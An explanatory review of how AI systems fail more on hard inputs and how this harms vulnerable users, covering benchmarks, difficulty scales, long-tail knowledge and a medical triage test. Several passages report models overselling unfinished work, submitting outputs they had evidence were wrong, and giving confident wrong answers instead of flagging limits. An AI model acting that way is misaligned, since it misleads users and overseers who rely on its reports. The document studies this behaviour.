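# Difficulty-dependent failure in deployed AI systems and its effect on vulnerable users

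## What difficulty-dependent failure is and when it counts as misalignment

Difficulty-dependent failure is the tendency of an AI system to do well on most requests and much worse on hard ones. The difficulty of an input is how likely a system is to handle it wrongly. Researchers ask people to rate difficulty, estimate it from models' results, or construct inputs meant to be hard. These failures matter especially for vulnerable users, who would be harmed more by a bad answer or are less able to notice and correct one. Most recent evidence concerns language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text and then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

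A chatbot that refers people to social services in Indiana might get two requests. A woman in Marion County asks for help with an electricity bill and says Friday morning suits her, and a local agency can help her then. A man asks for help with a bill and with food. No agency can see him at the time he names, though he would accept another if asked, and he says both that Thursday morning works for him and that he cannot do Thursday morning. The chatbot could make a plain mistake with either of them. Only with the man could it give up after an empty search, drop one of his conditions to get a result, or guess which statement about Thursday he meant. If it drops a condition or guesses, it could then give him a referral that looks as sound as the woman's.

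These requests follow the conditions in *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It draws on 3,971 real services and uses a language model to play the users. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, chose exactly the right services in 72.5% of conversations where a service matched the user's stated conditions, and in 55.8% where the user had to fall back on an alternative. It was right in 81.3% of the 48 conversations with users who answered plainly, and in 18.8% of the 48 with users who contradicted themselves. It did equally well whether users had one need or two (64.2%), so a request is not harder merely because it contains more needs.

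### Four separate claims

The subject joins four claims that researchers usually study apart:

Performance falls as inputs get harder, and the model hides the fall or makes it worse instead of flagging it. Hard inputs come more often from vulnerable users, and some users get worse treatment even on equally hard inputs.

None of these follows from another. A chatbot whose accuracy falls on harder requests can still warn users that a request is too hard for it, so they know to look elsewhere. A chatbot that treats everyone alike can still make more errors for vulnerable people if they send it harder requests. And a chatbot can serve some people worse even on easy questions.

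The indiana benchmark measures how much performance falls as requests get harder, with difficulty set by the benchmark's design. Its users are simulated, so it cannot show who sends hard requests. Li and colleagues note that people seeking such help are often socially vulnerable and that many may have limited digital literacy. This makes the claim about vulnerable users plausible for this kind of service, but it does not show that their requests are harder than other people's.

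Concealment can mean refusing without a real reason, agreeing with the user (by giving up a correct answer or by deferring from the start), simplifying until the useful part is gone, or presenting unfinished work as done. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) offers a rough measure of the general tendency. It counts a question as solvable if the model Qwen3-32B gets it right in more than half of repeated attempts. The model answered unsolvable questions in 20% of cases and declined solvable ones in 3.4%. It clearly leans towards answering, but "unsolvable" here includes questions it gets right nearly half the time, and answering those is not obviously wrong.

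Users often give no sign that an AI system has failed. In *Invisible Failures in Human–AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) found that 78% of AI failures in real conversations from the WildChat dataset drew no overt complaint or correction. This figure does not show that the model hid the failures.

The natural way to test for unequal treatment is to hold the questions fixed and change what the model is told about the person asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara did this for English proficiency, education and country of origin in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. Because the questions are fixed, this design isolates differences in treatment but doesn't measure how often each group asks hard questions in real life.

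### Why an average hides the pattern

A system's overall error is a weighted sum. For each level of difficulty d, multiply the share of inputs at that level, s(d), by the error rate there, e(d), and add up the results:

E = Σ s(d) × e(d)

Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of easy inputs wrong for everyone, but 30% of hard inputs from group A and 40% of hard inputs from group B. Hard inputs make up 5% of A's requests and 40% of B's. A's error rate is then 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.4%, and B's is 0.60 × 2 + 0.40 × 40 = 17.2%, about five times as high. If A sends nine requests for every one from B, the operator sees an overall error rate of 4.8% and has little reason to look further. A benchmark made up of requests like A's would give 3.4% and would not reflect B's higher error rate.

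The 13.8-point gap comes partly from the inputs and partly from how the chatbot handles them. If A sent hard inputs as often as B does but kept its own error rate at each difficulty level, its overall error rate would rise from 3.4% to 13.2%. This 9.8-point rise is the composition effect, the part of the gap that arises because B sends more hard inputs. The remaining 4.0 points, from 13.2% to 17.2%, are the conditional effect, the part that persists when the inputs are equally hard.

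The method is Kitagawa's decomposition. Evelyn Kitagawa, a demographer at the University of Chicago, published it in 1955 for questions such as how much of the difference between two populations' death rates is due to their different ages. Difficulty here takes the place of age. Kitagawa's own formula, as Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023) set it out in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, does not take either group as the standard. For the composition effect it multiplies the difference in shares at each level by the average of the two groups' error rates, and for the conditional effect it multiplies the difference in error rates by the average of their shares. The split therefore depends on the standard:

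| Error rates taken as the standard | Composition effect | Conditional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| Average of A's and B's | 11.55 | 2.25 |
| Group B's | 13.3 | 0.5 |

Each row adds up to 13.8. The rows differ only in how they allocate the 3.5 points that arise because B both sends more hard inputs and fares worse on them (0.35 × 10). Kitagawa also devised a three-part version that reports this interaction separately: 9.8 points for composition, 0.5 for error rates and 3.5 for the interaction. The right figure for the benefit of equal treatment to B is 4.0, since B's error would fall by that much if the chatbot handled B's hard inputs as well as it handles A's.

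In real data, the choice of standard can reverse a conclusion. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) compared male and female death rates in 139 subsets of intensive-care records in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, using the regression-based relative of Kitagawa's method. Swapping the reference group changed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets under linear regression and in 76 under a pretrained transformer, though only 2 and 19 of these reversals, respectively, were significant at the 5% level. They advise reporting results with each group as the reference. In the chatbot example, neither effect can change sign because hard inputs produce more errors in both groups and B never does better than A.

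The difficulty levels themselves are a bigger worry. If B's "hard" inputs are actually harder than A's, some of the ten-point difference between them comes from composition within the level but is counted as unequal treatment. An analyst can make the opposite mistake by estimating difficulty separately for each group from the chatbot's own errors. Bad treatment of B then makes B's inputs look hard, and the conditional effect is wrongly attributed to composition. More elaborate methods can still fail if the model behind them is wrong. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) applies the same kind of split to gaps in the performance of machine-learning systems, and in one of its simulations a standard linear decomposition ranked the most important variable last.

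### What training rewards

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to shape its answers. In preference-based training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. In reinforcement learning on graded tasks, the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training reinforces whatever behavior scored well. Many models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. This usually improves results on hard problems.

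Raters and graders can reward only what they detect, so on easy tasks they mostly reward good work. When a shortfall is hard to spot, an answer that glosses over it may score as well as a complete answer and better than one that admits the shortfall. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), suspects that this kind of grading is the main reason Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 oversold their work, mostly on tasks that were difficult, large or hard to check. The observations come mainly from one researcher's unusually demanding use of the models.

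### Misalignment or incapacity

The reason a chatbot gave a wrong referral matters to whoever has to fix it, even though it makes no difference to the person who received the referral. If the model lacked the ability, the remedy is a better model or a human adviser, but more ability alone will not fix a model that could already have done better. Jan Leike's essay *What is the alignment problem?* defines a capable system as one that could do the intended task, and an aligned system as one that does it as well as it could. Calling a failure misalignment therefore requires showing that the system could have done the task, which Leike acknowledges is generally very hard to prove when the system does not do it.

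*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives a test for misalignment. A model is misaligned if it produces one output where the user would prefer another, and it is capable of both producing the preferred output and telling which one the user wants. A model counts as capable if the ability appears when the request is reworded or after training on far less data than the model originally learned from.

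To apply the test, the researchers put three solved examples before each programming problem, which were either correct or subtly buggy. Codex wrote buggier code after the buggy examples, though its results after correct ones showed that it could do better. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap between the two conditions grew with model size. The researchers concluded that Codex was misaligned, but for the second half of the test they assumed that a little training would have taught the model to recognise the instruction. They also raised the objection that matters most for hard inputs, that a sufficiently unusual prompt may leave the model unable to write good code. This seemed unlikely for Codex, because its training data contained plenty of poor code, but the objection is much stronger for a request unlike anything in the training data.

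A model can also fail the test by not giving a warning that the user would have preferred to the output they got. A model that cannot solve a problem may still be able to tell that it has not solved it. If it could detect the failure but did not report it, the failure to solve the problem is incapacity, and the failure to report it is misalignment. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) sorts more than 3,600 failures by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in steps using tools. It distinguishes cases where the agent reasoned from a wrong belief from cases where it had explicit evidence that its output was wrong and submitted it anyway. Another language model sorted the failures, and people checked random subsets.

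More often, one has to ask the model. Greenblatt found that a model which had skipped part of a job would usually admit it at once when asked whether it had followed the full instructions. This suggests that the model could have volunteered the fact. But the question prompts the model to look for a gap, which is easier than noticing one unprompted. The Redwood Research post concedes that for many of its examples the line between misalignment and incapacity is unclear. A commenter on the post argues that knowing one's own limits is itself a capability, which current models largely lack.

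The opposing view holds that most failures on hard inputs are ordinary limits of ability. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They generally ran each question at least 30 times and split a model's error into bias, a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong outcome, and variance, the amount its outcomes differ between attempts. A model that gives a different wrong answer each time is probably not aiming at any of them. Across science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, longer reasoning went with more variance. This held even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so difficulty alone does not explain it.

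The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* replies that consistent errors don't prove that a model has a bad aim, since a model too weak for a task can fail the same way every time. One of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name for the consistency of errors across samples, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. Inconsistent answers are also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. If some attempts succeed, the model has some of the ability, and disagreement among its attempts is itself a reason for caution. Nor do inconsistent answers show whether a model warns users about its failures, since it could make a different mistake on every attempt and report success every time.

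A model's internal activity before it answers contains some information about whether it will fail. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained simple linear predictors, called probes, on this activity. Their predictions correlated with the model's actual success rate at 0.40 to 0.64, and with difficulty estimated from people's results at 0.83 to 0.87. The model therefore represents what people find hard more clearly than what it will itself get wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that whether a system fails predictably needs measuring separately from its accuracy, and the probes show one reason why. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) adds that most studies of this kind do not control for the difficulty of the problem, so a probe that seems to detect an error may only be detecting a hard question. This information could justify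 a warning that similar questions often go wrong, but not a claim that a particular answer is wrong.

The more informative experiment would ask the model the same neutral question after right and wrong answers to equally hard questions, and after finished and unfinished jobs of the same size. If the model admits fault mainly when it has failed, it can tell its failures from its successes, and its failure to report them in ordinary use begins to look like misalignment. If it admits fault just as readily after good work, it is only responding to the question. As a further check, similar to the Codex test, researchers could give the model a small amount of training to volunteer warnings. A model that could already recognize its errors should then give warnings that track errors on new tasks, while one that couldn't would only learn to hedge on everything that looks hard.

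## How difficulty is measured and how errors change with it

Researchers need a scale of difficulty to compare answers to equally hard questions. They build these scales in four main ways, and a question can rank as hard on one and easy on another.

### Four kinds of scale

The simplest way to measure difficulty is to ask people. Teachers assign questions to school grades, experts mark them easy, medium or hard, and researchers ask members of the public how many other people would answer them incorrectly. People can make these ratings before any model is tested on the questions. But the ratings reflect what people expect to be hard, which may differ from what is hard for a model.

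Item response theory, a method from educational testing, works from results. It estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker, and researchers now use language models as the test-takers. In its three-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply success falls as questions get harder, and c is the chance of guessing correctly, such as 0.25 with four options. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version that fixes a at 1 and adds guessing only for multiple-choice questions. In this version, without guessing, a model of ability 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty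 2 and 12% at difficulty 4.

Only the gap between ability and difficulty affects the result, so the zero point is arbitrary and scores from two separate sets of models are not directly comparable. A new question has no score until models have tried it. The method is also partly circular, because the models whose failures marked a question as hard will do badly on it. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated difficulty from the public results of thousands of models, then checked the scores on the Qwen3 family, which was outside that set. Qwen3 accuracy also fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

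A third scale uses the time a task takes a skilled person. The evaluation group METR brought this measure into wide use in 2025, mainly for software tasks. It puts the logarithm of the person's time, t, in the place of difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of 30 minutes or less. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore can't be relied on to finish a two-hour task.

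Time is an easy measure of difficulty to understand, but it doesn't separate a task's length from its intricacy. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake in 90% of attempts and a hundred steps in only 37%, so a long task can be hard even if every step is easy. Time also works better for tasks that people do in stages, such as repairing a program, than for questions whose answer an expert either knows or doesn't.

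Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, instead rate what a task demands. Their 18 scales run from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover volume and atypicality (how unlike familiar material the task is), which make a task harder without requiring more skill. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions on these scales, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with a consensus of human raters. Because the ratings don't depend on test results, they can cover questions that no model has been tested on.

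The levels are less well established. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten should be able to meet a level-2 demand and one in a thousand a level-4 demand. Yet on the scale for understanding other minds, Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4 for a well-known test that most schoolchildren pass. In the test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. The researchers leave proper calibration to future work.

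Even so, the ratings help explain why a model can score very differently on tests with similar labels. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 61.8% on the easy part of the olympiad benchmark OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard part. All three supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The two parts of OlymMATH place similar demands on a model except in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning, where the hard part demands more.

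### Where the scales disagree

Kordi and colleagues compared difficulty estimated from models' results with measures based on people, and mostly found weak correlations or none. The strongest correlation was 0.56 (1 would mean identical rankings), for answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems. The number of solution steps had a correlation of 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, questions with longer answers were slightly easier for models (−0.28).

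Other comparisons found closer agreement. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, median difficulty for models generally rose across the five levels people had assigned, with exceptions such as the lowest level in geometry. In *RankLLM* (2026), 20 people judged which of two questions in the same subject was harder, and a score computed from models' answers matched their consensus 90% of the time. *RIDE* (2025) reports much weaker agreement for mathematics problems rated on a competition scale. Its Kendall rank correlation of 0.25 means that people and models would order about 62% of pairs the same way, ignoring ties, compared with 50% by chance.

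The findings conflict partly because studies measure human difficulty differently. Answer length and school grade are not judgments of how hard a question is, and a fourth-grade question can be harder than a fifth-grade one. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) measures how much human graders agree on the marks for children's short answers, and finds no reliable link between that agreement and how well models grade the same items. But graders often disagree because the marking scheme is vague, which is a different problem from difficulty. The result also depends on the range of questions. Almost any two scales will rank adding 50-digit numbers as harder than adding single digits, but they may well rank two problems from the same exam differently.

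People can therefore judge large differences in difficulty fairly well, but not small ones. A user can reasonably expect more mistakes on a complicated tax question than on a simple one, but can't tell which of two ordinary-looking tax questions the model will get wrong.

### Early models had no error-free level

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, asked whether models fail where people expect them to. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BigScience's BLOOM family. Some were raw models, trained only to predict text, and the rest had been trained further to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

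The researchers used five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming information, for example by rearranging a schedule. Each came in 15 wordings. For each kind of task, they chose a feature that tracked how hard people expected it to be, such as the number of letters in an anagram, and converted it to the percentage of people expected to fail, from 0 to 100.

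They then looked at three things. Difficulty concordance is how much errors concentrate on the questions people find hard. Avoidance is how often a model gives no answer, either because it declines or because its response doesn't address the question. Prompt stability is how consistent the outcome is when the prompt's wording changes.

Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but models made errors at almost every level of difficulty. Models that could solve very hard problems still missed very easy ones. The only near-exception was GPT-4, which answered science questions almost perfectly up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the easiest level.

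Avoidance was common in the raw models but almost disappeared in GPT-4, replaced by plausible wrong answers. It also didn't generally rise with difficulty, as it should if models were declining the questions they were likely to get wrong. Some of the earlier avoidance was accidental, since raw models often produced irrelevant text, so the drop doesn't show that models became less able to recognize their limits. When the later models did avoid a question, they more often gave lack of knowledge as the reason. Users were still worse off in one respect, because a plausible wrong answer is harder to recognize as a failure than irrelevant text.

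Human checking did not make up for this, because participants who judged the models' outputs often accepted wrong answers, including on questions they could recognise as hard. Checking came close to being safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which take little work to check however hard they are to solve. The models with further training were less sensitive to prompt wording, though wording still changed the outcome for some questions at every level of difficulty.

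### What newer models show

The 2024 study excluded models that use tools or reason at length before answering. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues showed that OpenAI's first reasoning models could fail in the same way. The model o1-preview unscrambled the letters of "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On several very hard tasks, o1-preview and o1-mini worked for 50 seconds or more and then gave a wrong answer without expressing doubt. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it was.

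The 2026 demand scales provide more systematic evidence from 15 models up to o1, which answered 84% of the questions correctly. Success rates still fell along a logistic curve as demands rose. Reasoning models did markedly better than the others on quantitative and logical problems, but their success rates also fell when the questions got harder.

Newer models do decline some questions they should not answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller models. The models scored 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1 when the right response was to decline because information was missing, and 0.78 to 0.90 when the evidence was fabricated. They did much worse on questions with an impossible premise. A question that is simply too hard may not give a model anything as specific to detect as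 a missing fact.

Rewording causes fewer failures than it used to, at least in the strongest models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) used a strict score that requires a model to handle all ten related versions of an instruction. For instructions about word counts, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% on the ordinary score to 88.0% on the strict one, while Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. If GPT-5 had an independent 96% chance on each version, it would handle all ten only about 66% of the time. So its failures seem to cluster on particular instructions, and rewording one of those may not help much.

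*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy overall, but the remaining errors were concentrated in questions about probability and in areas where the science is changing. These studies support the claim that errors still rise with difficulty, but none repeats the 2024 design on the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how large the rise is now.

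### Whether the model makes the same mistake twice

A model that is wrong 40% of the time on a question may give the same wrong answer each time it fails, or a different one. To measure this, Hägele and colleagues used the split into bias and variance described earlier:

Error = bias² + variance

Incoherence = variance / error

Bias here is the distance from the model's average response to the right answer, and variance is the spread around that average. Incoherence runs from 0 to 1.

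If a model passes a pass-or-fail test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so incoherence (variance divided by error) equals p. Over a set of such tests, incoherence is the chance that a failed attempt would pass if the model tried again. A value of 0.3 means that, on average, three in ten failed attempts would pass on a second try.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They used multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), 500 real programming problems from SWE-Bench, and safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being shut down. On GPQA and MMLU they also varied the worked examples placed before each question, so part of the variance comes from changes in context.

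The models were more incoherent and generally less accurate on questions they reasoned about for longer. Reasoning length was a rough measure of difficulty that different models shared, though it had little relation to GPQA's human difficulty labels.

Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty, but their remaining errors did not always become more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, incoherence on MMLU fell with model size for easy questions but stayed level or rose for the hardest group, where the trend was noisy. Bias on those hard questions shrank faster than variance, so inconsistency made up a larger share of a smaller total error.

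A user who asks a hard question again on another day may get a different wrong answer. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time about whether someone qualifies for a benefit, and gives one wrong answer 25% of the time and another 15%. Two separate attempts will disagree about 55% of the time. When they agree, they are right about 81% of the time. Asking twice is therefore a useful check, but someone who asks once sees one confident answer and no sign that the next might differ.

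Asking a model the same question several times and combining its answers reduces random errors but does not correct consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, and the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while the bias stayed the same. If a model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, the majority answer from three attempts is right only 35% of the time. Asking a different company's model may not help either. In the medical genetics study, different model families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, possibly because they had learned from overlapping data.

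Inconsistency can also affect whether a system finishes a job. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several made no errors when they completed the task but failed to complete it on at least one run, which a single run could easily have missed.

### Testing the objections

Incoherence is the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure how large the error is. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, while an excellent model whose rare mistakes are random scores close to 1. A model with 20% error and incoherence of 0.5 has far more variance (10 points) than one with 2% error and incoherence of 0.9 (1.8 points). Anyone deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know its total error as well as its incoherence.

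The ends of the scale can also be misleading. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues say a score of 1 means that errors are random. But a model that guesses evenly among four options scores only 0.5 on the squared-error version of the measure, because its guesses have a consistent average that is far from the right answer.

On a single pass-or-fail test, incoherence equals the success rate, so it falls as the test gets harder. For incoherence to rise from easy to hard questions, the way failures are spread across them must change. The arithmetic therefore doesn't support some critics' argument that the main result is trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are random.

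Such a change need not mean that the model is behaving more erratically. Suppose a model always answers 97 of 100 easy questions correctly and is always marked wrong on the other three because the answer key is wrong. Its incoherence is 0. If it answers each of 100 hard questions correctly half the time, its incoherence on those is 0.5. Hägele and colleagues assume that the answer keys are correct, so any wrong keys add to bias, and they have the most effect where real errors are rare. Partial ability on hard questions could therefore explain at least part of the rise. On questions far beyond the model's ability, pass-or-fail incoherence would drop back towards 0 because every attempt would fail.

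Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question avoids this problem. A critic has proposed another explanation for the result, which is that a long argument can make more answer options look plausible than a short one, whichever model is reasoning. The experiment can't rule this out. However, when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that extra reasoning does not in itself make answers inconsistent, and that an unusually long attempt is more likely a sign that the model is struggling.

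Critics also say that the paper overstated the effect of size, and the evidence mostly supports them. The claim that larger models are often more incoherent rests on the hardest question groups, on small models trained to imitate an optimisation procedure, and on a survey in which 11 people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence or coherence. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the larger ones were more consistent on four of the five groups of MMLU questions. The revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as "inconsistent", which fits these results better.

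The most disputed inference is that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what developers wanted, and they expect bias to dominate when such a mismatch exists. Raters create this mismatch when they reward an answer for hiding its gaps, and a benchmark that scores only the final answer would not detect the hidden gaps.

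### Why small tails go unseen

Most benchmarks contain too few hard questions to measure performance on them well. If 3% of a 1,000-question benchmark is hard, that is 30 questions. A system that gets six of them wrong has an observed error rate of 20%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The margin is 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n), where e is the error rate and n is the number of hard questions.

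| Hard items | Margin around a 20% error rate | Items to sample at random if 3% are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 points | 1,000 |
| 100 | 8 points | 3,300 |
| 300 | 4.5 points | 10,000 |
| 680 | 3 points | 23,000 |

The overall score is no better at revealing a problem. If the error rate on the 30 hard items doubled from 20% to 40%, the total error rate on the 1,000-item benchmark would rise by only 0.6 percentage points. This is smaller than the margin of error, which is 1.4 points when the total error rate is about 5%.

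Comparing two groups of users takes even more data. Suppose, as in the earlier chatbot example, that the error rate on hard requests is 30% for group A and 40% for group B. A study needs about 350 hard requests from each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level. If hard requests make up 5% of A's requests and 40% of B's, getting that many by random sampling would take about 7,000 requests from A and 900 from B.

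Sun and colleagues proved that if a model's performance changes only within a range of difficulty where a benchmark has no questions, no number of repeated runs can guarantee that the benchmark detects the change. They placed the questions of 25 benchmarks on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, and in eight of them the largest gap between questions covered at least a tenth of the scale. One of the eight was AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions and a largest gap of 0.18. Benchmarks with many more questions can also have large gaps, such as the programming benchmark HumanEval, which has 164 questions and a gap of 0.17.

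To save the effort of random sampling, testers can seek out hard questions and then weight the results by how often such questions occur in real use. Item response theory can't select new requests, because it needs models' answers first. Demand ratings can, though imperfectly. A predictor built on the ratings by Zhou and colleagues was tested on benchmarks that weren't used to train it. When one question that a model got right was compared with one it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success about 75% of the time. Testers who relied on the predictor alone would miss some of the questions that models fail, so they would also need a random sample of the requests it rates as easy.

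## Rare facts and atypical cases

A request that is easy for a person with the right background can be hard for a model if its training data contained few similar examples. A housing adviser in a small county may know the local eviction rules well, while only a handful of the model's training documents cover them. The long tail consists of the many kinds of input that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of use. It includes rare facts, such as those eviction rules, and atypical cases, which are unusual versions of something common. For example, a model may miss a heart attack without chest pain even if its training data covered heart attacks extensively.

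### Why models handle rare material worse

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) traces the problem through every stage of building and running a model. It begins with the text a model learns from, because a few facts appear very often on the web and most appear rarely. If the second most common of a million facts appeared half as often as the most common, the third one-third as often, and so on, the top 1,000 would account for 52% of all mentions and the rarest 900,000 for only 16%.

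Training adjusts a model's weights to make the correct next piece of text more likely. On average, a fact's share of these adjustments is proportional to how often it appears in the training text. Repetition reinforces the adjustments for a common fact, but training on other text can undo the few made for a rare one.

Training also rewards good guesses. If a model doesn't know who an obscure person from eighteenth-century France was, it can still do fairly well by predicting that the person was a peasant, an example Badhe and colleagues use. Training reinforces this guess because it is often right across all such people, but it reads like a known fact when the model applies it to one of them.

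Common patterns also interfere with rare ones. A model has to represent more concepts than it has separate dimensions for, so the representations overlap, and those of rare concepts overlap more than those of common ones. Models also process text in short pieces, and an unusual name often breaks into many pieces that mean little on their own. The same problems affect languages with little text online.

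A model may fail to recall a fact it has stored. Recall can depend on a prompt that closely resembles the text where the fact appeared, so a small change of wording can prevent it. Many systems also discard the least likely options before choosing each word. Suppose a model gives the usual answer a probability of 96% and the correct but rare answer 4%. A system that keeps the fewest options whose probabilities total at least 95% will keep only the usual answer, so it will never give the rare one, however many times the user asks.

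Tests tend to miss the problem because they mostly cover the same common material. Many well-known benchmarks draw on standardised exams and Wikipedia trivia. In the imaginary set of a million facts, a model that could answer questions about only the 100,000 most common facts would score 84% if questions were drawn in proportion to how often each fact is mentioned, but 10% if every fact were equally likely to be drawn. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, yet models of this kind often produced fake citations for local or obscure jurisdictions.

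In early work described in the survey, Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's ability to answer a question depended directly on how often the fact appeared in its training data. Zhang and colleagues later proposed that error rates rise steadily as a subject becomes less popular, without a proportional drop in the model's confidence. Frequency on the web is only a rough guide to what matters, because a fact that is rare there may be basic knowledge in contract law or materials science.

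### How far the gap has narrowed

Larger models have more capacity, so they retain more rare facts. But increasing model size has mostly improved knowledge of common facts, and learning progressively rarer facts requires ever larger increases in size. Developers can also give rare examples more weight in training, but this risks making the model worse on common ones.

Retrieval helps more with rare facts. The system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages, so the model doesn't have to rely on memory. This works particularly well for events that happened after training. It works less well when the search favours popular documents, or when the passages disagree and the model has to choose between them. Retrieval can also cause errors on common questions that the model would have answered correctly from memory. Some systems therefore search only when a question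 seems to involve a rare fact, which requires them to identify such questions first.

Longer reasoning helps when a model can derive the answer from information it already has. A model can calculate a drug dose from a patient's weight, but it can't deduce a county court's filing deadline that it never learned. The size of the benefit for rare facts is not well established.

Atypical cases are harder to fix than missing facts, because the system has to recognise the case. In MIMIC-RD, a study of rare diseases that Badhe and colleagues cite, open-source models missed about 60% of the diseases even though the prompts described the relevant signs. A document about the disease would have helped only if a search based on those signs had found it.

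### Rare subtypes inside a common label

Atypical cases often share a label with typical ones, so a model can do well on the label as a whole while consistently failing on a subtype within it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. In medical imaging, which they study, a model with high overall accuracy may be unable to detect a rare but aggressive form of cancer.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 scans labelled "cancer", of which 50 show the aggressive form. A model that finds 97% of the ordinary cancers and 20% of the aggressive ones still finds 93% of all cancers. Training tends to produce this result because the features that ordinary cancers share are enough to classify most scans correctly.

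An average over easy and hard inputs can hide a failure in the same way, but an analyst with difficulty scores can split that average. With hidden stratification, nobody has recorded the subtype, so someone has to suspect that it matters and relabel the data before any result can show the failure. Commercial leaderboards rarely report results for such subgroups even when the labels exist.

A label such as "emergency" can hide subtypes too, and the best-known recent test of a medical chatbot is a good example.

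### ChatGPT Health and the emergencies it missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in February, reported that the chatbot missed about half of the emergencies in the main test.

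Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in 21 fields of medicine. Each had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added measurements such as laboratory results and vital signs, for a total of 60 vignettes. The researchers presented each vignette in 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance. For each of the 960 prompts, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

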